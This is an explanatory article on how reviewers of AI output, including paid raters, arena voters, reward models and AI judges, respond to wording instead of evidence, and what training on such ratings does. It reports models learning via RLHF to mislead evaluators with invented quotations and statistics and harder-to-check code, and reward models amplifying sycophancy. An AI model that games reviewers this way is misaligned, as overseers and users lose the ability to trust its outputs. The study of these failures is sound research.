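# Reviewers who judge wording instead of evidence in AI oversight

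## What reviewers read and what makes an output true

AI oversight means reviewing what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it, rewards it or releases it. The reviewer may be a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers, an expert panel, a company's executives or a second AI model. Reviewers see text or a picture, but whether it is true usually depends on facts outside it, so they can approve an output because of how it reads or looks.

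In an early case that involved no language, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgments in 2017. A person watched two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal, and the learning algorithm trained the robot to behave more like the clips people picked. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot meant to grasp objects instead held its hand in front of them, which looked like a firm grip from the camera's position. It learned to do this because raters preferred clips that looked like grasping. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

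The output here is what the robot did. The evidence is anything that bears on whether it held the object, above all the positions of the hand and the object. The verdict is the rater's choice of clip. The simulator tracked those positions, but the video didn't show depth, so even an attentive rater could choose wrongly. The white lines restored some of the missing evidence. When the output is a text, its wording can mislead a reviewer in the way the camera angle could mislead the rater.

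### Why reading is cheap and checking is dear

Judging by eye is appealing largely because it takes little time and money. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the research behind the robot hand, estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labour, or less than four seconds each, and cost roughly $36.

Text takes longer to review, and experiments usually limit the time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed three minutes for passages from the same collection. The correct answers in that collection came from panels of three to five people with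 no time limit, and Wen and colleagues consider such review too expensive for training at scale.

Checking even a small fact takes time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. A correct judgment took 45.8 seconds on average with the full article, 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs and 25.4 seconds with an AI-written explanation of the answer. But people who got the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were correct.

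How much more work it takes to check an output than to read it varies a great deal by task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a finished sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve, while fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests beforehand, and nobody has done so for most essays, summaries and pieces of advice.

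Sometimes even a careful reviewer cannot catch an error, because it does not have the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. The reply sounds modest and careful, but it is wrong, because one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An AI model that reviewed the reply alone found no fault with it in any of three runs, but flagged it once it had the passages. On a larger set of texts with known errors, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a reviewer flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. Three AI reviewers scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between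 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source mattered much more than the reviewers' prices, which differed at least tenfold.

### Convincing and true

How convincing an output is and whether it is true are separate properties, so four combinations are possible. The table shows the result of each when a reviewer judges by wording alone.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Reviewer accepts it, correctly | Reviewer accepts it, wrongly (false positive) |
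| Unconvincing | Reviewer rejects it, wrongly (false negative) | Reviewer rejects it, correctly |

Specialists can miss convincing falsehoods, at least for a while. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining jury at first found their judgments formally correct and polished, but a closer reading showed that they cited statutes that do not exist or applied real provisions to unrelated points.

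It is harder to show that reviewers reject true answers for awkward wording, because a reviewer who rejects a clumsy answer may have trouble with its content instead. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) separates these explanations for AI models that grade students' mathematics. Its researchers took 72 student solutions on which the AI grade had been far off and rewrote each in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The grade was still far off for 88.9% of them. Untidy presentation therefore explains only a small part of those errors, and most came from difficulty following how students actually reason.

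The two errors also differ in how people discover them. Someone who knows that a rejected answer was right can object, but a false positive prompts no such objection because it passed review by seeming correct.

A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right, and it can be high even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 810 of the 900 right answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The reviewer is correct 86% of the time but has a false positive rate of 50%. Only about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the system made few errors. If the system were wrong half the time and the reviewer accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 36% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

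### The wording effect and the truth effect

To find out what a reviewer responds to, an experimenter can vary presentation and correctness independently. The wording effect is the change in approval when only the presentation changes and the facts stay the same. The truth effect is the change in approval when only the correctness changes and the presentation stays the same. Here are some invented approval rates:

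| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 65% |

The wording effect is the difference across each row. Polished wording adds 15 percentage points for correct answers (85 − 70) and 25 for wrong ones (65 − 40), an average of 20. The truth effect is the difference down each column, which is 30 points with plain wording (70 − 40) and 20 with polished wording (85 − 65), an average of 25. A reviewer who always judged correctly would show a truth effect of 100 points and a wording effect of zero.

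In this example, however, polish helps wrong answers 10 points more than right ones, which the averages don't show. The truth effect therefore shrinks by the same 10 points when the wording improves. The bottom row is also the false positive rate, which rises from 40% to 65% even though the answers are just as wrong.

Ratings gathered in ordinary use cannot provide these numbers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 AI responses rated by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and the language of refusal tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. Wording may explain part of this result, but a longer response may also contain more, and no statistical analysis of such ratings can fully separate length from content.

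Experiments are more informative when they vary one thing at a time. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) compared AI translations that favoured readability with ones that favoured fidelity to the original. For simple source texts, people rated the faithful version higher, by a little over half a standard deviation. For complex ones, they rated the two about equally. Each version traded one quality for the other, so the ratings show only the balance of the two effects. Even so, the faithful version lost its advantage on the complex texts, where fidelity was harder to judge.

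A cleaner separation comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave language models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate, and asked for a single estimate. One source described a plausible method. In some versions it gave no statistics, in others valid ones, and in others impossible ones, for instance a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. Pradhan and Goley scored that source's influence as

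(estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (the source's own figure − average of the other sources),

so that 0 means the model sided with the others and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. When the source stood alone against the rest, valid statistics raised its influence, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of the same increase. Roughly three quarters of what good statistics earned, then, came from having statistics on show, and a quarter from their being possible.

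The models were able to catch the error, at least for customer retention. When given only the retention claim and told to review its statistics, each of the six models identified the impossible margin in at least 95% of trials, though they mostly missed a subtler flaw in a marketing scenario. In the middle of another task, they mostly did not check the retention claim's statistics.

### When wording ought to count

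Reviewers are often right to respond to wording. If somebody asks for a letter of condolence or a simpler explanation of a tax form, they mostly want the right tone and clarity, and a reviewer can judge both from the page. The people in Chen and colleagues' data rated the importance of fluency at 86.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 88.7 for factuality. When a model refuses a request, a reviewer can see from the text whether it declined politely or lectured, but whether the request deserved a refusal may depend on facts that aren't in the text.

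Wording can also be a fair clue to quality. In what psychologists call the lens model, a person who cannot observe a quality directly estimates it from visible cues. The estimate is only as good as the link between cue and quality, and that link can break. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined the link in three large archives of research papers. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but with a worse chance among papers that did. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, since reviewers may themselves respond to prose. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that polished prose used to take effort, which careful teams were more likely to make. Once polish takes almost no effort, readers can infer little from it about the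 care behind a paper.

### The main procedures and their terms

Most of the procedures that use these verdicts grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the robot hand. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect ratings, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. They use a reward model because having people rate every output during training would cost too much. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people now use the term loosely for several overlapping methods, some of which learn from the ratings directly, without a reward model. In every version, a reviewer's mistake lets one bad answer through and also becomes part of what the model learns.

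An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. Training with its ratings instead of human ones is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two variants, in which developers either fit a reward model to the AI judge's preferences or take the reward directly from the judge. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but low in bias and AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, so that an AI judge with flawed principles passes on the same flaw every time. This description seems to understate human bias, because the robot hand succeeded through a weakness that any rater watching the same video would have shared.

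A rubric is a written list of criteria that a reviewer marks as met or unmet, or sometimes grades by level. The criteria can be about truth ("states the correct dose") or wording ("explains the dose clearly"). A rubric with only wording criteria gives a reviewer no reason to look anything up.

In debate, originally proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. The hope is that an opponent with something to gain will point out errors the judge would have missed, based on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

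These procedures give reviewers different material. In human rating, the rater typically sees a prompt and one or more responses to it. In debate, the judge sees the question, the competing answers and the debaters' statements. In review against written principles, an AI judge receives the prompt, the candidate responses and the principles, as in the instructions that *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reproduces. In company sign-off, as described in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*, executives base their decision on test results, an internal advisory group's recommendations and a written justification that the risks are acceptable.

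## How human raters judge AI answers

Human raters usually work under time pressure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes the instructions for a typical task. A crowd worker read a request to a chatbot and two responses, then scored each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Raters were told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each response if they had sent the request. The instructions did not mention checking facts. Raters earned 30 pence per pair, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. Four people scored each response, and the researchers averaged their scores.

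Raters of commercial chatbots have worked under similar pressure. Google's guidelines for Bard, its 2023 chatbot, let them grade some answers from their own knowledge or a quick web search and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes these guidelines and reports that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper interview with a rater for Gemini, Bard's successor. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that US raters on this work earned $16 to $21 an hour. It also includes Google's reply that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly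 affect its models.

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), programmers judged about 90 pairs of code samples an hour when they gave only a numeric preference, and about six an hour when they also had to write their reasons.

Much of the recent evidence comes from public comparison sites, known as arenas. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives every AI model a strength β such that

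log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B).

On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The rating counts votes the same way whether accuracy or neat headings decided them.

### Why raters fall back on wording

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one that comes to mind more readily, without noticing the switch. A rater may have to do a search to find out whether an AI's answer is correct, but only has to read it to judge whether it sounds knowledgeable. A hurried rater can therefore end up rating the answer's correctness by how knowledgeable it sounds.

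People can also be more likely to believe a statement because it is easy to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance. The usual explanation is that familiar things are easy to take in, so people mistake ease for familiarity. Similarly, HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes a study in which people thought that humans and AI systems were more confident when they answered quickly, even when that was unjustified.

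Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall impression of a response can affect their judgment of its facts. They included some responses that a model had written for a different request. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions asked for factual accuracy regardless of the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which was negative in this case. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors that fit it.

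### What a single score leaves out

The first of their two main experiments tested how well an overall score reflects particular faults. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers marked ten types of error, including refusals of reasonable requests, off-topic text, repetition, misstatements of the request and factual errors. A separate group gave the texts overall scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

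Refusals lowered ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request had a much smaller effect. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, which the researchers attributed to their rarity. Raters agreed with each other more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), because refusals are obvious and factual errors have to be looked for.

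Raters gave facts little weight, perhaps because they noticed the errors but didn't mind them much, or because they missed them. The question they had to answer was part of the problem, because people who first went through the list of errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

The second experiment suggests that raters missed errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions, hidden from the raters, to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors as before, with advice to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair, which at the median rate works out to under three minutes for two responses and the whole list of errors. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers then carefully marked 300 of the responses themselves. The table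 gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The error rate measured by the researchers roughly doubled from the cautious to the authoritative answers, while the rate measured by the crowd workers fell by more than two thirds. The instructions changed the content as well as the wording, so wording alone may not explain the difference. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But if the crowd workers had been tracking the errors, they would have marked more of them in the authoritative answers, not fewer.

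The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, so a rater who took technical vocabulary as a sign of accuracy would have been right on this sample. That is hard to square with a simple account of raters being fooled by style. However, with about 60 responses per instruction, the gap is roughly four responses. The crowd workers' own error marks hardly differed between the two kinds of answer.

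Rated quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response sounded and at 0.53 with how complex it was. These correlations don't show whether assertiveness raises scores or good answers just sound more assertive. The results from the hidden instructions weakly suggest that assertiveness raises scores, since authoritative answers scored slightly above the baseline and cautious ones scored worst. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in too many other ways to tell whether RLHF was the cause.

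### Length, formatting and citations

These models were from 2023 and made errors that current ones mostly avoid, but presentation still sways raters. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then invited people at a conference and online to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

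Some of this preference is surely sensible. The lowest-rated chatbot gave answers shorter than 150 characters about a fifth of the time, and a voter who asked for an analysis had good reason to reject a couple of lines. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) is a better test of length itself, because it varied the length of an AI system's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

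The largest recent source on formatting is an arena that the French government runs. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes across 116 models. After they accounted for which model wrote each answer, its length and other features, a typical increase in bold text (one standard deviation) went with 11% higher odds of winning. This would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 52.6%. Vocabulary variety had a somewhat larger association, at 16.8% higher odds. The association with bold was much weaker among people who had exchanged several messages with the models before voting (3.1%) than among those who voted after one (15.8%). Longer acquaintance may weaken the effect of formatting, but people chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

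Fewer studies have directly tested how formatting affects human raters. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, one of them the first author, compared 30 pairs of responses. They chose the version with markdown, such as headings and bold text, in 57% of their 60 verdicts. This result could easily arise by chance.

Citations show more clearly whether raters judge evidence, because someone can check whether a source supports its claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on AI systems that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim beside it. Voters rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273 in the Bradley–Terry model. Similarly, the language models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment gave impossible statistics most of the credit they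 gave valid ones.

### Confidence and hedging

People also respond strongly when an answer expresses doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in ones that began "I am somewhat sure". This response is often right because hedges are useful evidence when they reflect real uncertainty, but they can mislead people when they don't.

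*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affect whether people accept an AI system's turns. When the experimenters hedged all of the system's wrong turns and none of its correct ones, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. In a second condition, the system placed hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on actual errors. Acceptance of correct turns that it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of errors it failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The differences in this second condition were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with people following the hedge and having little other information to judge by.

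A correct answer can lose raters' approval by admitting doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a human bias against uncertain language in RLHF datasets and attributes trained models' reluctance to express uncertainty to this bias.

### Correcting public rankings for style

Arena operators have tried to take presentation out of their rankings by statistics. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method, known as style control, in 2024. It adds differences in style to the equation for each vote:

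log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The method divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 40 tokens (word fragments) against 20 counts as a much larger gap than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest published weight, 0.249. At that weight, if two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes.

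Once the method had estimated the weights, the β values gave a new ranking, in which GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The incentive to please voters became obvious in April 2025, when the site's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Style control has been the site's default view since May 2025.

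The correction can make a large difference. On the French arena's live ranking in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In Huang and colleagues' study, a chatbot that NVIDIA had trained led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the correction and was level with it afterwards.

It is much less clear that the corrected rankings measure ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven sets of capability tests. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though each drop could have been due to chance. On the broadest measure, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correction for formatting, and 0.635 after correction for length and language as well. Huang and colleagues also found almost no change,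 from 0.73 to 0.72. Ability tests and votes measure partly different things, so a good correction need not raise the correlation. But if capable models tend to write fuller and better organised answers, style control removes some real quality along with the bias.

The weights can also be unstable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports fairly stable weights between April and July 2025, on a dataset of 140,000 conversations. But between Huang and colleagues' two rounds of around a thousand votes each, the weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. None of these corrections accounts for how assertive an answer sounds, the feature that misled Hosking and colleagues' raters most.

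### What expertise, training and pay change

The best evidence that expertise helps comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an arena for scientific questions. It began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who received an hour of training. They favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and penalized those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154), whereas the general public in *Search Arena* had rewarded irrelevant citations. The coefficient for length was 0.141 for the researchers and 0.334 for the public.

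The two sites differed in more than expertise. The researchers voted on answers to scientific questions, and Zhao and colleagues had removed bold text, bullet points and emojis from those answers beforehand. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes and controlled for how much each answer contained that the other did not. Length then had no significant effect, which suggests that the researchers had valued longer answers largely for their content. Extra citations slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning, but this does not hold in every scientific setting. In *OmniScientist* (2025), answers to literature questions did better the more citations they had, even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

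Specialists can also apply a stricter standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts in empathic communication, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 criteria. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the results depend on who does the rating, but not which verdicts were right, because consistent raters can be consistently wrong.

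Expert judgment is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected about 3,070 judgments of legal work from 51 lawyers, whose time the researchers valued at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. The numeric preferences between code samples cost about 16 euro cents each. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for AI-training work in law, medicine and finance across platforms on 4 December 2026. None of these studies varied pay alone, so they don't show whether better-paid raters check more. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers twice as much per pair for marking errors as for giving scores, but the workers still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

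Some AI companies now pay professionals to write answers rather than compare them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes workers who spend hours on a single request, writing an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what makes it ideal. They have to decide what a good answer contains, which a rater can avoid when choosing between two finished answers.

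## What training on human ratings does to a model

A model trained on ratings, unlike one trained to imitate ideal answers, has to find outputs that score well, and these may be unlike anything the raters saw. Which outputs it finds depends on how closely the score follows the truth. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what developers want, such as a program that passes every test. Human judgement is the verdict people reach in limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgement, usually a reward model, and is the number training actually raises.

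Human judgement can be far from correct. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. The training reward can also differ from human judgement.

### From ratings to a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which arenas also use for rankings, so the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. They adjust the scores until these odds match the raters' choices as well as possible. Any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected answers improves the fit, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

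Fitting a reward model to human ratings can turn a mild tendency into a fixed rule. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which raters preferred the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Suppose the figure is 60% and a reward model can detect only length. The best fit then scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher in every pair (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40), so the model never ranks the shorter answer first, even though raters chose it 40% of the time. Real reward models detect much more than length, so the effect is weaker, but in the same direction.

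In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models directly with people. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing the rest of the content as little as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

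The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, in roughly 15% of pairs, because people like lists too. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, when only one answer had list-style formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The small imbalance for jargon went with a large disagreement later, although the sample does not establish that the imbalance caused it.

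### When selecting for a high score lowers truth

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An invented example shows what this does to truth. Give each candidate a value T for truth and a value S for wording. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and

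score = 0.3T + 0.9S + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.1. The developer keeps the best of 16 candidates. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected changes are

change in T = 1.77 × Cov(T, score) ÷ SD(score)

change in S = 1.77 × Cov(S, score) ÷ SD(score).

The covariances depend on ρ, the correlation between truth and wording among the candidates. Cov(T, score) is 0.3 + 0.9ρ and Cov(S, score) is 0.9 + 0.3ρ. The variance of the score is 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.54ρ + 0.1, which simplifies to 1 + 0.54ρ.

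| | T and S independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Change in score | +1.77 | +1.51 |
| Change in wording | +1.59 | +1.55 |
| Change in truth | +0.53 | −0.31 |

When an answer's truth and wording are independent, selection makes answers truer, but it improves their wording three times as much. The remaining wrong answers are much better written, so a reviewer who judges partly by wording will accept more of them. The false positive rate can therefore rise even as the answers improve.

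When ρ is −0.5, selection makes the answers less true, yet a developer who looked only at the score would see a rise almost as large as in the other case. Truth falls whenever 0.3 + 0.9ρ is below zero, or when ρ is below −1/3. With a weight a on truth and b on wording, the condition is a + bρ < 0, which is possible only if wording has more weight than truth. Generating more candidates makes the loss of truth larger. The best of 1,000 scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and truth then falls by 0.57 instead of 0.31.

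The correlation ρ can be negative, even though people who know a subject often write well about it, because ρ describes the candidates that one model produces for one question. If the correct answer has to admit doubt or tell the user something unwelcome, the candidates that raters would enjoy most may well be wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that covariance decides the direction for any trait of an answer, without assuming normal distributions. For best-of-N selection,

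change in trait = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Raising U to a high power leaves weight only on answers near the top, so a trait spreads if it is over-represented there.

RLHF usually goes further than selection and changes the model itself. Developers train the model to maximize average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the weight of reward relative to the penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and then rescaled. When β is small, the average change in a trait is roughly β × Cov(trait, r), which in the invented example again has the sign of 0.3 + 0.9ρ. When β is large, rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change, so an average measured before training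 doesn't guarantee which way the trait will move.

Shapira and colleagues applied this to one form of sycophancy, agreement with a user's false belief. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. For each factual question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-N selection with an ordinary model. Larger values of N produced more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and less honest on others, which an overall average would hide.

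In this theory, the problem comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it favours agreement when the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are above zero. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but it could matter for anyone who trains on votes from public arenas, where visitors judge answers to their own questions.

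### Testing a trained model on people

An answer can earn a high training reward without fooling a person, because it may exploit a flaw that only the reward model has. Wen and colleagues therefore had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Their 2024 experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

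In the reading task, Llama 2 answered questions about stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. A task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and a general one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the evaluators' agreement with each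 other (0.63).

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset, did not tell evaluators which model had produced an output, and paid more for correct verdicts. Both groups could check the evidence, since the readers had the passage beside the answer and the programmers could write their own tests and run the code.

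| | Change in approval | Evaluation errors, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

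Carelessness does not explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes both times. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Judging by the evaluators' comments, the reading model made up quotations both before and after training. Before training, the quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. After training, the quotations seemed to support the chosen answer and the argument stayed consistent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so evaluators had trouble following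 the logic and relied on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

The researchers also trained models to maximize true correctness instead, and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate grew much less than before. On the reading task, approval hardly changed, because the reward had not improved the arguments and many evaluators said they were unsure. This is fairly good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than training itself, had made the wrong answers more convincing.

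### The dispute over the setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut versions with the full ones, and it classified about 86% to 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The trained models they reproduced gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers, which is a reasonable policy for a model that lacks the information to answer.

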